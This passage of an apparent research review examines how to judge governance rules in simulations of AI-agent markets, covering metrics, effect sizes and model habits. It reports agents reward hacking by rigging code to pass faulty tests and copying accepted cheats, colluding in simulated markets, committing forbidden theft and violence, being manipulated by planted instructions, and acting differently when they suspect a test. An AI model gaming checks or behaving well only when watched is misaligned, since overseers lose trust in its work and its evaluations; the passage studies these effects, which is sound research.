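Results about a model can also become outdated. Developers replace their models every few months and eventually withdraw the old ones, after which nobody can repeat the experiment exactly. A finding about GPT-4o may still hold for its successors, but somebody has to rerun the experiment on them to find out.

### Habits that nobody would have scripted

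The best argument for using real models is that they have habits no programmer would think to include. *Magentic Marketplace* provides good examples. Its assistant agents shop for customers, and its service agents represent fictional Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wants certain items and amenities, and a purchase is worth a fixed sum minus the price if it includes all of them, and nothing otherwise. The assistants search, ask questions, receive offers and pay.

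Every model in the study strongly preferred whichever offer arrived first. First offers won 60 to 100 per cent of the time and third offers rarely did, which typically gives the fastest business an advantage of 10 to 30 times over a slower one. The preference was weakest when GPT-4.1 chose contractors, where the first offer won 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent, a ratio of 4.5. The researchers think the agents accept the first acceptable offer without comparing it with others. Position in the search results, however, hardly mattered to the stronger models.

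Taking the first offer seems to hurt customers, although it does no harm when the offers are equally good. When the number of search results rose from three to a hundred, customers' welfare fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 (running with minimal reasoning) and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Longer lists include more unsuitable businesses, and an assistant that contacts them is more likely to receive a poor offer first.

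Whether a rule works can depend on a habit like this. Suppose a regulator requires platforms to show at least fifty sellers in order to increase competition. Scripted shoppers that pick the best offer on the list would benefit, while these assistants would probably do worse. A rule that held all offers for a minute and then delivered them together might help the assistants a great deal without helping the scripted shoppers.

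But the habit depends on the surrounding software as well as the model. A company that sells a shopping agent could program it to wait for five offers, which would largely remove the advantage of speed. The simulated agents also never learned from earlier purchases. The experiments, with five runs each, are strong evidence that the 2025 models had this habit in this set-up, but weaker evidence that shopping agents on sale now have it.

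A weak model can also seem resistant to manipulation because it fails at the task. In the same study, some businesses tried to manipulate the assistants with fake awards or hidden instructions. Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, sent these businesses very little money, mainly because it was bad at completing purchases. Qwen3-4B, a newer and smaller model, could complete purchases and was easy to manipulate. Someone testing an anti-fraud rule on the older model would have found little fraud to prevent.

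### Towns with one model and a town with four

Real markets will contain agents from several developers. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, compared five simulated towns of ten agents each over 15 days. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The agents can talk, trade, steal, hit one another and burn down buildings, and they die if they run out of energy. They can also propose laws, which need 70 per cent of the vote to pass. The constitution, prompts and tool descriptions all forbid theft, violence and arson.

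| Town | Alive after 15 days | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | No crimes; 58 proposals, with 98% of votes in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Crimes kept accumulating throughout |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | All dead within four days, after much violence |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few crimes; nobody voted |
| Mixed | 3 | Crimes rose quickly, then levelled off |

If agents behaved the same regardless of which models shared their town, the results from the single-model towns would predict those from the mixed town. In the single-model towns, all the Claude and Gemini agents survived and none of the Grok or GPT-5-mini agents did. The mixed town had two Claude agents, three Gemini, three Grok and two GPT-5-mini, so five should have survived, but three did. Akkil and colleagues find a similar discrepancy in the share of each model's actions that broke a rule.

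| Model | Own town | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

They suggest that agents absorb the norms of those around them. Grok's tenfold drop fits that account, but the higher rate comes from a town that destroyed itself in four days, and the lower from three agents in a town that lasted much longer. Claude's increase amounts to three offences in 8,168 actions, all by one of its two agents. The three Gemini agents in the mixed town had offence rates of 7.8, 3.1 and 0.6 per cent, a 13-fold range among agents with the same model and neighbours.

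The main weakness is that the figures come from one run of each town, although Akkil and colleagues say they ran each "several times" and saw the same broad pattern. The ten agents in a town are not independent observations, because one early fire can change what all of them do. If the repeats agree, chance is unlikely to explain why four models given the same rules produced four very different towns. The smaller comparisons between a model's own town and the mixed one could easily come out differently in another run, and Akkil and colleagues present them as illustrations and make no causal claim.

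### How cheating spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives much stronger causal evidence that agents change one another. Reward hacking means earning a passing grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or break its instructions by rigging its code to pass. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents.

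When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, agents could read what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. The model and the prohibition on cheating were the same in both groups.

Catching and rejecting cheats did not stop other agents from cheating in two experiments. In the first, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Labelling it as accepted but later reversed by an audit lowered copying from 96 to 68 per cent. In the second, an AI reviewer read every submission and let through only one of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents who saw these cheats went on to cheat. The rejected code still showed them how to pass a faulty test that no honest solution could pass.

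A common governance rule is to inspect work and reject what breaks the rules. A simulation with scripted agents would count each rejected cheat as harm prevented, but Vaid's results show that this count is incomplete. They also point to a better rule, because a warning from an honest teammate greatly reduced cheating when the record did not label the cheat as accepted. With one unlabelled cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. When the record labelled the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent still cheated after a warning.

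He then built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in every network. On the first problem, cheating spread to 30 per cent of agents within a few rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but stayed at 12 per cent when they posted warnings. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The same networks would therefore have supported opposite conclusions about whether cheating spreads, depending on the problem.

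The choice of model mattered just as much. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The tasks differed as well as the model versions, so it is unclear which difference reversed the ranking. All the networks ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the models most prone to copying. A few agents that never copy, placed between the others, might slow the spread considerably, but networks made of a single model can't test this.

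### When an agent thinks nothing is real

Unlike a scripted agent, a language model may infer whether its market is real, and the prompt often indicates whether it is. Erlei and Meub told their agents to pretend to be participants in an experiment and not to break character. Even without such an instruction, a market with two companies, two products and round numbers looks like an exercise. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite earlier research in which models behaved differently when they inferred that they were being tested.

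A sandbox could look safer than the real world if agents behave well because they expect to be graded. It could also look more dangerous, because a simulated trader that cheats freely may do so because it correctly believes that nobody will lose any money.

A deployed agent may also suspect that it is being tested, and it may be wrong. For example, an operator might tell a model that it is in a simulation when its tools can, by mistake, reach real computers. If the model discounts the signs that the computers are real, it may do harm it would otherwise have avoided. Its behaviour in the sandbox would then be a good guide to its behaviour outside, but only while it held the mistaken belief.

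Such suspicion can distort the measured effect of a rule as well as the overall level of the results. Suppose a model colludes in 60 per cent of runs when it believes the market is real and in 20 per cent when it suspects a test, and that a new rule changes neither rate. Without the rule, the model suspects a test in a fifth of runs, so collusion averages $0.8\times 60+0.2\times 20=52$ per cent. The rule adds an official notice about monitoring to the prompt, which looks artificial and leads the model to suspect a test in half of runs. Collusion then falls to $0.5\times 60+0.5\times 20=40$ per cent, so the rule appears to reduce collusion by 12 percentage points, although the whole drop comes from increased suspicion.

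More realism may help, but it is hard to know when there is enough. Emergence World gives its agents real weather and news, and its designers say it is "not a sandbox" for that reason, yet anyone in its town can still punch a neighbour by calling a function. A researcher could ask copies of the agents, in a separate branch of the conversation, whether they think the setting is real, and compare the answers with and without the rule. The answers wouldn't prove what drove the behaviour, but if they differed between conditions, the comparison would be unreliable.

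### What better sampling can fix

Much of the trouble in this section comes from generalising from too few cases. If a rule's effect varies from one model to the next with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and runs of the same model vary by $\sigma$, then an average over $M$ randomly chosen models with $n$ runs per condition has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{M}+\frac{2\sigma^2}{Mn}}$$

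If $\tau = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$, in units of the collusion tier, the standard error with one model and 15 runs is 0.62. Raising the number of runs to 1,500 lowers it only to 0.50, because the first term doesn't shrink. Using six models with 15 runs each lowers it to 0.25. A researcher with a fixed budget should therefore usually add models before adding runs. The same reasoning applies to prompt wordings and tasks, as Vaid's second problem shows.

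Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues partly follow this logic. One of their tests treats each of the six pairings, not each run, as an observation. All six improved under enforcement. A result this extreme would have a 1 in 32 probability by chance alone, the lowest that six observations allow. Even this slightly overstates the evidence, because the six pairings contain only three different models.

When agents copy or attack one another, a mixed population behaves differently from the average of its models run alone, even if that average is weighted by market share. Researchers therefore need to test a range of mixtures and run each one several times.

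Testing more models doesn't help if none of them has the disposition being studied. If every commercial model declines to play the attacker, testing ten of them doesn't show how well a rule withstands attack. The researcher needs a model trained to attack, or a search for the most damaging behaviour the rule allows. Researchers also can't test next year's models. Running several generations of the same model family may reveal a trend, such as growing skill at evading a rule, but extending that trend to future models is a forecast.

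Errors that all the models share are the hardest to notice, because agreement between models looks like confirmation. If every model suspects it is being tested, or takes the first offer because the sandbox delivers offers one at a time, a larger sample makes the estimate more precise without correcting the error. To find such an error, researchers have to change the sandbox, for example by delivering the offers together, and check whether the rule still has the same effect.

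## What counts as a good outcome

Even if a sandbox's conditions differ only in the rule and its agents behave as real ones would, researchers still have to reduce thousands of trades to a few numbers before they can compare the conditions. Two sensible ways of doing this can lead to opposite conclusions from the same runs.

Much of the trouble in judging outcomes comes from confusing value that a trade creates with value that changes hands. If a lamp costs $20 to make and is worth $50 to a buyer, selling it creates $30 of value at any price in between. A rule that only lowers the price moves money from the seller to the buyer and creates no value. Taxes and fines also move money, from the agents who pay to whoever receives the revenue, so society loses only if they prevent worthwhile trades or the revenue is wasted.

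People outside the trade can lose too. If making the lamp pollutes a river and costs residents downstream $35, the sale leaves society $5 poorer, even though the buyer and seller both gained. Counting only one side of the trade is just as misleading. In Zhu and Chang's hotel market, the rules helped guests equally with either scripted hotel, but total welfare fell with one and rose with the other.

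### Counting harm twice or not at all

Aiersilan and Savitt found that charging agents for the harm they do turned welfare negative without making the market any safer. The fall in welfare comes almost entirely from how SWARM adds up payoffs. For an interaction with probability $p$ of being beneficial, the two parties' expected surplus $S$ and the expected harm to outsiders $E$ are

$$S=p\,s^{+}-(1-p)\,s^{-},\qquad E=(1-p)\,h$$

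Here $s^{+}$ is the parties' gain from a beneficial interaction, $s^{-}$ their loss from a harmful one, and $h$ the damage a harmful one does to everyone else. The agent that proposes the interaction, $a$, and the agent that accepts it, $b$, then receive

$$
\begin{aligned}
\pi_a&=\theta S-\tau-c_a-\rho_a E+w\,r_a\\
\pi_b&=(1-\theta)S+\tau-c_b-\rho_b E+w\,r_b
\end{aligned}
$$

The proposer's share of the surplus, $\theta$, is one half in every scenario, and $\tau$ is any payment from $a$ to $b$. The costs $c$ include taxes and audit penalties, $r$ is an agent's reputation, and $w$ is the weight of reputation in its payoff. Each party pays a share $\rho$ of the harm. If both shares are equal, the two payoffs add up to

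$$\pi_a+\pi_b=S-2\rho E-(c_a+c_b)+w\,(r_a+r_b)$$

The terms $\theta$ and $\tau$ cancel, as they should, because they only divide value between the parties. But the sum omits the harm when $\rho=0$ and subtracts it twice when $\rho=1$, because each party then bears all of it.

Toxicity was 0.315 at every value of $\rho$, so the average $p$ was 0.685. The harm level $h$ was 2, and every scenario with that harm level has $s^{+}=2$ and $s^{-}=1$. An average interaction therefore had a surplus of $2\times0.685-0.315=1.055$ and caused harm of $2\times0.315=0.63$. The table compares the reported welfare with the welfare calculated from these figures.

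| Share charged to each party ($\rho$) | Reported welfare | Times the harm is subtracted | Payoffs per interaction | Value with harm subtracted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 262.14 | 0 | 1.055 | 0.425 |
| 0.1 | 229.18 | 0.2 | 0.929 | 0.425 |
| 0.3 | 163.24 | 0.6 | 0.677 | 0.425 |
| 0.5 | 97.32 | 1 | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| 0.7 | 31.38 | 1.4 | 0.173 | 0.425 |
| 1 | −67.51 | 2 | −0.205 | 0.425 |

Reported welfare falls linearly, by about 33 for every 0.1 added to $\rho$. The charge changed who paid for the harm but not the amount of harm. Subtracting the harm once therefore gives $1.055-0.63=0.425$ in every row, so by this measure the charge had no effect on welfare.

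Welfare appears to be the sum of payoffs. Aiersilan and Savitt don't define it, and the sample program on the software's download page, *SWARM*, prints a value called "welfare" without giving a formula, but the reported numbers are consistent with this inference. If raising $\rho$ from 0 to 1 lowers the parties' combined payoff by 1.26 per interaction, the total fall of 329.65 implies about 262 interactions. The welfare of 262.14 without a charge is then 1.00 per interaction, close to the 1.055 that the formula predicts before taxes and other costs. If welfare had included the harm once in every row, it would not have changed with $\rho$.

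Aiersilan and Savitt conclude that a full charge ($\rho=1$) makes the market unsustainable at this level of harm. Agents who lose money on average would indeed leave, if their scripts allowed it. But at $\rho=1$ the two parties to a trade together pay twice the damage they do. A Pigouvian tax equals the damage, which here means $\rho=0.5$ for each party, and trading is still profitable at that rate. Summed payoffs are therefore a reasonable guide to whether agents would stay in the market, but they are a poor measure of whether the market makes society better off.

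The SWARM project has run into a version of this problem. Its website reports that populations with only 20 per cent honest agents had 55 per cent higher welfare than entirely honest ones. It calls this "Purity Paradox" a measurement artifact that disappears when $\rho$ is at least 0.5. At 0.5, two charges of half the harm each add up to the whole harm, and above that the honest populations do better.

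### What taxes and freezes cost

SWARM's other rules need similar corrections. Raising the tax from zero to 10 per cent cut welfare from 136.15 to 108.50, but these totals leave out the tax revenue because nobody in the simulation receives it. The website describes the tax as a percentage of payoffs. If so, payoffs before the 10 per cent tax were about 120.6 and the revenue was about 12.1, or 44 per cent of the apparent loss. A real platform could spend that revenue or hand it back. Only the rest of the loss reflects trades that no longer happened or became less valuable.

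Reputation causes a different error. An agent's reputation adds to its payoff, so welfare includes it as if it were income. If reputations are positive on the whole, a rule that makes them fade lowers welfare even when every agent trades exactly as before. This could account for some of the fall in welfare from 117.72 to 108.16, which Aiersilan and Savitt attribute to cooperative agents losing motivation.

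Freezing agents is the most interesting case because it prevents trades. With the baseline's payoffs, the parties' surplus from an interaction is $3p-1$, which is positive when $p$ is above one third. Subtracting the harm to outsiders leaves $5p-3$, which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.6. Interactions with $p$ between one third and 0.6 therefore raise SWARM's welfare measure but make society worse off, so a rule that blocks them appears harmful.

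In the published figures for the strict market, tightening the freeze threshold from 0.80 to 0.35 lowered welfare by 26 per cent and toxicity by 8 per cent. Dividing welfare by the surplus of an average interaction gives the approximate number of interactions, ignoring taxes, audits and reputation.

| | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus per interaction | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| Harm per interaction | 0.98 | 0.90 |
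| Estimated interactions | 123 | 83 |
| Total surplus | 147 | 109 |
| Total harm | 121 | 75 |
| **Surplus minus harm** | **26** | **34** |

The stricter threshold gives the better outcome if we count the effects on outsiders. Toxicity understates the improvement because it is an average over accepted interactions and doesn't reflect their number. It fell by only 8 per cent, but total harm fell by about 38 per cent because there were also fewer interactions.

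Counting harm to outsiders doesn't always favour the stricter market. At a toxicity of 0.300, the average interaction was worth more to the parties under strict governance than in the baseline, but after subtracting the external damage it was worth less (0.40 compared with 0.50). That difference comes from the payoffs Aiersilan and Savitt chose for the two markets, so it isn't evidence against the rules either.

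### "Severe collusion" that lowers prices

In the Cournot experiment, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues judge the rule by its effect on the collusion tier, which depends on two measures of how companies divide their output. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares for a product, so with two companies it runs from 0.5 for an even split to 1 for a monopoly. The coefficient of variation (CV) measures how far a company specialises, and is the standard deviation of its output across products divided by the average.

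For each measure, the "excess" is the proportion by which it exceeds its value in the Cournot–Nash equilibrium:

$$\text{excess}=\frac{\text{observed}-\text{Nash}}{\text{Nash}}$$

| Tier | Criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, no evidence | Neither excess is above zero |
| 1, mild | Some excess, but below the limits for tier 2 |
| 2, moderate | CV excess above 0.25 or HHI excess above 0.15 |
| 3, strong | CV excess above 0.75, or HHI excess above 0.50, or both above 0.50 and 0.30 respectively |
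| 4, severe | CV excess above 1.50, or HHI excess above 0.80, or both above 1.0 and 0.50 respectively |

None of the criteria mentions prices or total output, which are what matter to buyers. Buyers' surplus is the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they paid. With a price of $P=100-Q/2$, it is the area of a triangle:

$$\text{buyers' surplus}=\tfrac{1}{2}(100-P)\,Q=\frac{Q^2}{4}$$

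It therefore depends only on the companies' total output, and the tier depends only on how they divide that output. The next table shows five possible outcomes for one product, which costs one company $40 a unit to make and the other $50. The same outcomes apply to the other product, with the two companies swapped.

| Outcome | Output (low-cost, high-cost company) | Price | Buyers' surplus | Companies' profit | Total | Tier |
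|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cournot–Nash equilibrium | 46.7, 26.7 | $63.33 | 1,344 | 1,444 | 2,789 | 0 |
| Equal shares of a restricted output | 30, 30 | $70.00 | 900 | 1,500 | 2,400 | 0 |
| Monopoly division | 60, 0 | $70.00 | 900 | 1,800 | 2,700 | 4 |
| Lopsided overproduction | 80, 5 | $57.50 | 1,806 | 1,438 | 3,244 | 4 |
| Low-cost company at full capacity | 100, 0 | $50.00 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 3,500 | 4 |

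Monopoly division is rightly labelled severe collusion, because buyers lose a third of their surplus. When the companies make 80 and 5 units, the outcome also counts as severe collusion, because the CV is 0.88, compared with 0.27 in equilibrium, a relative excess of 2.24. But buyers are then 34 per cent better off than in the competitive benchmark, and the companies earn slightly less.

The best outcome for society is also in tier 4. In that outcome, the company that makes each product most cheaply supplies all of it and runs at full capacity. Fierce price competition would lead to much the same result, because the low-cost company could charge just under $50 and take the whole market. Two companies that restrict their output and split the market for each product equally would get a tier of 0, even though buyers do as badly as under monopoly and both companies earn more than in equilibrium.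 The enforcement program might still flag such a pair, because it looks for outputs that stay suspiciously similar.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report that companies in the original experiments, which ran on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, often overproduced and settled at about the 80 and 5 units in the example. The version of *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) that covers six newer models doesn't mention the 80/5 split, but it distinguishes dividing the market from harming buyers by reporting buyers' surplus alongside the HHI. Many of the models divided the market, and only a few also cut production at buyers' expense.

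One run with GPT-4.1 was harmful by both measures. The HHI reached 1, and buyers had 73 per cent of their equilibrium surplus, which corresponds to about 62 units of each product. The outcome was more mixed in a case recorded in the notes of a company running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its competitor had abandoned product A and was making 85 units of B, and the price of A had risen to $72.50. Buyers of A then had a surplus of 756 instead of 1,344, while buyers of B had at least 1,806, so division hurt only the buyers of A.

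The profits that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report don't establish how harmful the collusion in their runs was. For runs without a rule, they give an average "profit excess" of 26.63. This matches the total profit from an entire run ($79,829) divided by the companies' joint equilibrium profit in a single round ($2,889), minus one. The figure therefore mostly reflects the length of the run and doesn't show that the companies earned more than 27 times the competitive level.

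They don't state that length, though one sample notice comes from round 25. If runs lasted 25 rounds, the companies earned about 11 per cent more than in equilibrium, while a perfect monopoly division would have earned them 25 per cent more. If runs lasted 28 rounds or more, the companies earned less than in equilibrium. Over 50 rounds, as in Lin and colleagues' experiments, they would have earned 45 per cent less. In that case, many of the "severe" colluders were overproducing, which lowered prices for buyers.

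Market structure is still worth watching. Market division is illegal, and an authority can observe market shares more easily than a company's costs. Lin and colleagues also report that companies never returned to a product once they had abandoned it, so a company that overproduces today could raise its price later without facing a rival. On this view, the tier measures the risk of future harm rather than present harm. A lower tier is then evidence that the risk is lower, but it doesn't show that buyers are better off.

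### Rules and scores that share a measure

The collusion tier has a further problem as a test of enforcement, because the researchers score the result by HHI and specialisation, which the penalties also target. The detection program looks for high values of both, and a fined company gets no relief until its market's HHI has fallen to 0.65 or below. A fall in the tier therefore shows that companies changed what the program was monitoring, but not that buyers benefited.

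Suppose enforcement moves the companies to the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, which lowers the tier from 4 to 0. Buyers gain 444 per product if the companies started from monopoly division but lose 462 if they started from 80 and 5 units, even though the score improves by the same amount in both cases.

Goodhart's law applies to researchers who tune a rule to a score as well as to agents who try to evade it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tied their penalties more closely to the tier by screening out schemes that didn't reduce severe collusion as the tier defines it. They then collected new runs, which protected them against picking a scheme that had just been lucky, but not against picking one that lowered the tier while doing little to lower prices.

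Every run already recorded prices and quantities, so calculating buyers' surplus would require no new runs. If that surplus rose under enforcement, the case for the rule would be much stronger than it is based on the tier alone.

A score can also penalise the behaviour it is supposed to encourage. In one of Aiersilan and Savitt's companion experiments, Claude agents given prompts that stressed safety scored slightly higher on toxicity than the other agents. The program that scored the conversations rated their cautious language about monitoring their partners as uncooperative. None of the experiment's 19 comparisons was statistically significant after correction, so the evidence that safety prompts raise toxicity scores is weak, but the mechanism is still worth taking seriously.

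If caution lowers SWARM's engagement signal by 0.3 for the diligent agent in the earlier example, the agent's score falls from 0.72 to 0.66 and its $p$ from 0.81 to 0.79, which adds about 0.02 to its toxicity. Toxicity rose by the same amount when the tax went from zero to 30 per cent. A rule that makes agents write more carefully could therefore look harmful even if it prevented real harm, and a rule that rewards cheerful messages could look successful.

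### A community of one

Rehm's main measure of success in the fishery is "intact-community survival", which he explains as survival without uncontrolled starvation. The measure ignores expelled agents, so a community can count as intact even after expelling some of its members.

The difference matters most under fatal scarcity, where self-government succeeded in only one of 40 runs. That community survived by passing a law that removed four of its five agents, including the law's author. By Rehm's measure, it did better than a community that kept three agents alive to the end after losing one to starvation. A measure based on the number of agents still fishing would reverse that ranking.

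One could defend the measure by arguing that an orderly decision to leave is better than starving. How much better depends on what happens to an expelled agent, which the fishery simulation doesn't model. In Rehm's separate voting experiment, some ballots stated that the expelled agent would leave unharmed and others that it would die. If exile means death, a law that expels four agents saves only the one that remains.

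Rehm's main measure ranks letting the models reason at length and giving the community a treasury as equal remedies, but the two differ on other outcomes he reports.

| Outcome under fatal scarcity | No remedy | Reasoning at length | Treasury | One-agent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody starved in 12 rounds | 2.5% | 27.5% | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| At least one agent left after 12 rounds | 25.0% | 37.5% | 32.5% | 27.5% |
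| Average number of survivors | 0.45 | 0.82 | 1.40 | 0.47 |
| Overfishing score | 57.7 | 35.0 | 57.3 | 48.6 |

The treasury left about 70 per cent more survivors than reasoning at length, because most of its successful communities kept all five agents. But it did not reduce overfishing, whereas reasoning at length reduced it a great deal. A government might choose the treasury to protect its citizens for a year, but it would have reason to prefer reasoning at length, or a combination of the two, if it wanted to still have a lake in ten years.

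### One index or several outcomes

Researchers sometimes try to settle such conflicts in advance by combining the outcomes into one index. In 2022, Zheng, Trott and colleagues published the AI Economist, a simulated economy in which a program learns to set taxes by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error guided by a score. The score multiplies productivity, which is the agents' total income, by equality. For $N$ agents with incomes $x_i$ and a Gini coefficient $G$, the usual measure of inequality, it is

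$$W=\left(1-\frac{N}{N-1}\,G\right)\sum_{i=1}^{N}x_i$$

The appeal is that neither a rich but very unequal society nor an equal but poor one can score well. The formula also contains a precise judgement about whose income matters, which becomes visible when one ranks the agents from the poorest, $x_{(1)}$, to the richest, $x_{(N)}$, and rearranges the terms:

$$W=\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{2(N-k)}{N-1}\,x_{(k)}$$

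With four agents, the weights from poorest to richest are 2, 1.33, 0.67 and 0, so an extra dollar adds two to the index if it goes to the poorest agent and nothing if it goes to the richest. If the incomes are 10, 20, 30 and 40, the index is 66.7. A tax that destroyed 9 of the richest agent's 40 would leave the index at 66.7, although society would have lost 9 per cent of its income. Some people would accept this result and others would not, but few would expect it from an index described as "equality times productivity".

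An index still has advantages. A program that learns to set taxes by trial and error needs a single score to maximise. A regulator choosing between two rules must also weigh the outcomes, and writing down the weights beforehand makes it harder to adjust them later to favour a preferred rule. If a study reports seven independent outcomes and a rule affects none of them, there is about a 30 per cent chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and a researcher who chooses the main result afterwards can present that one as the finding.

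Reporting only the components can also leave out social welfare, which is what matters. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*, by Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, observes that research on cooperation among self-interested agents has often tried to maximise the frequency of cooperation while minimising the cost of incentives, and that the effect on social welfare remains largely unexplored. A scheme could produce frequent cooperation with inexpensive incentives and still reduce welfare, for instance by inducing cooperation that leaves the agents worse off overall.

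The case for reporting several outcomes is that the weights in a combined score are value judgements, which readers can't undo if they see only the total. Someone who thinks exile is as bad as starvation can't work out their own verdict from Rehm's success rate, but can from the number of survivors. It is also harder to game several measures at once. Companies that lower their HHI by sharing each product equally might satisfy a structural score, but if they also cut production, the harm would show up in buyers' surplus.

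These arguments are compatible if researchers name one main outcome in advance, define it by a formula, and publish the components. They can then report how much weight a reader would have to give some component for the verdict to change. For the freeze thresholds in SWARM, let $\kappa$ be the value of a unit of harm to outsiders relative to a unit of surplus for the trading parties. Using the rough totals above, the stricter threshold is better when

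$$109-75\kappa>147-121\kappa$$

or when $\kappa$ is above roughly 0.8. A reader who gives outsiders' losses the same weight as the traders' gains should therefore prefer the stricter threshold, and one who gives them half the weight should prefer the lenient one. SWARM's reported welfare sets $\kappa$ to zero.

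## What an effect size from a simulation means

SWARM's welfare has no natural unit, so a reader can't tell whether a loss of 64 is serious or minor. Researchers usually divide the difference by the spread between runs, or work out how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. Both calculations come from experiments on patients, pupils and wheat fields, where the results vary naturally and every extra observation costs money. In a simulation, the researcher decides how much the runs can vary, and a thousand extra runs may take an afternoon of computing.

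### Dividing by the noise

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical standard deviation (SD) within the two groups:

$$d=\frac{\bar W_0-\bar W_1}{s},\qquad s=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(s_0^2+s_1^2\right)}$$

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and anything above 0.8 is large. If d is 1 and the results are bell-shaped, a random run from the better condition does better than a random run from the worse one about 76 per cent of the time.

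In the tax experiment by Aiersilan and Savitt, welfare averaged 136.15 without a tax (SD 6.11) and 72.40 with a 30 per cent tax (SD 6.80). That gives

$$d=\frac{136.15-72.40}{6.46}\approx 9.9$$

The reported d uses an SD formula that understates the spread in a sample of five, and correcting it lowers d to 8.8. Either value would be extremely large for a medical trial, but here it mostly reflects how similar the five runs are. Every run has the same seven agents, payoffs and bell curves, and the seed changes only the random draws, which largely average out over 300 steps.

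A claim about taxes in general has to allow for other agents and payoffs too. Suppose the plausible alternatives spread welfare with an SD of 60. Then

$$d=\frac{63.75}{\sqrt{6.46^2+60^2}}\approx 1.1$$

The 60 is illustrative, but it isn't unreasonably large. In the same market, changing only the freeze threshold produced average welfare ranging from 38 to 147, with an SD of 47 across the five settings. The tax lowers welfare by 64 units in both calculations.

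The lower d doesn't cast doubt on the harm from the tax. If a researcher runs each configuration with and without the tax, anything that changes welfare equally in both conditions cancels out, and only variation in the loss matters. One hint of that variation in SWARM is that a 15 per cent tax reduced welfare by 37 in the main experiment and by 25, about a third less, in a companion experiment that started from a different level.

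Aiersilan and Savitt also report a d of 11.30 for the adaptive acceptance threshold. This doesn't show that adaptive acceptance has a stronger effect than the tax, because d also depends on how much the runs vary. If the figure refers to the 137 per cent rise in welfare, the SD between runs was about 12 per cent of welfare under the fixed threshold. If the runs had varied twice as much, the same rise would have given a d of 5.65.

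Raising the harm charge from zero to the full amount lowered reported welfare by 330, which gives a d of about 26, the largest in any of the published sweeps. But almost all of that fall came from the way SWARM's payoffs count harm.

### Significance for the price of more runs

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if the rule had no effect. It is not the probability that the rule has no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. For two conditions with $n$ runs each, a standard test uses

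$$t=d\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}$$

and p shrinks as $t$ grows. Anyone who can afford more runs can therefore make p as small as they like, provided that the true difference isn't exactly zero.

SWARM's audits had almost no effect. Auditing half of all interactions lowered mean welfare from 111.89 to 106.74, an effect size (d) of about 0.4 after correcting the standard deviations. If the means and standard deviations stayed the same, more seeds would change the statistical significance as follows.

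| Seeds per condition | t | p |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 9.0 | less than one in a billion |

The audits cost five units of welfare in every row.

White, Rassweiler and colleagues made this objection in their 2014 paper, *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*. In one of their examples, another team compared three versions of how lobsters hunt on a simulated reef. With some 24,000 runs, the differences between versions had a p below $10^{-15}$, but the team looked at the results and concluded that the choice of version hardly mattered. White and colleagues prefer that researchers decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then report the size they find.

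They also argue that the test is pointless because the programmer gave the conditions different settings and so already knows that they differ, but this is too strong for governance simulations. SWARM's harm charge can't affect how its scripted agents behave, so its true effect on toxicity is zero, and no number of runs would make it significant. Runs can also be expensive. Rehm had 40 per condition and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had 90, few enough that chance is still a plausible explanation for differences between conditions.

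Troitzsch's *Simulation Experiments and Significance Tests* also puts effect size ahead of significance, and adds that the distribution of results matters more than a test of averages. The collusion tiers support this. Under enforcement the average tier was 1.82, but 48 per cent of runs were in tier 1 and 24 per cent were still in tier 3 or 4. The tiers are also ranks, so a step from 3 to 4 need not be as serious as a step from 1 to 2, and numbering them with different gaps would change d. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore treat their test of the average tier as descriptive and put more weight on the share of runs in the top tiers.

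Reporting effect sizes instead of p-values does not correct errors in a simulation's assumptions. Hofmann, Meyer-Nieberg and Uhlig (2018), in *Inferential Statistics and Simulation Generated Samples*, imagine a barber who tries out a second barber for one day, builds a queueing model from that day's figures and runs it 1,000 times. The simulation predicts that adding the second barber will be profitable, with a p-value of 0.001. But if that day was unusual, the effect size is as wrong as the p-value. A confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the data, would be just as misleading, because more runs narrow it around the result implied by the barber's assumptions without moving it towards the truth.

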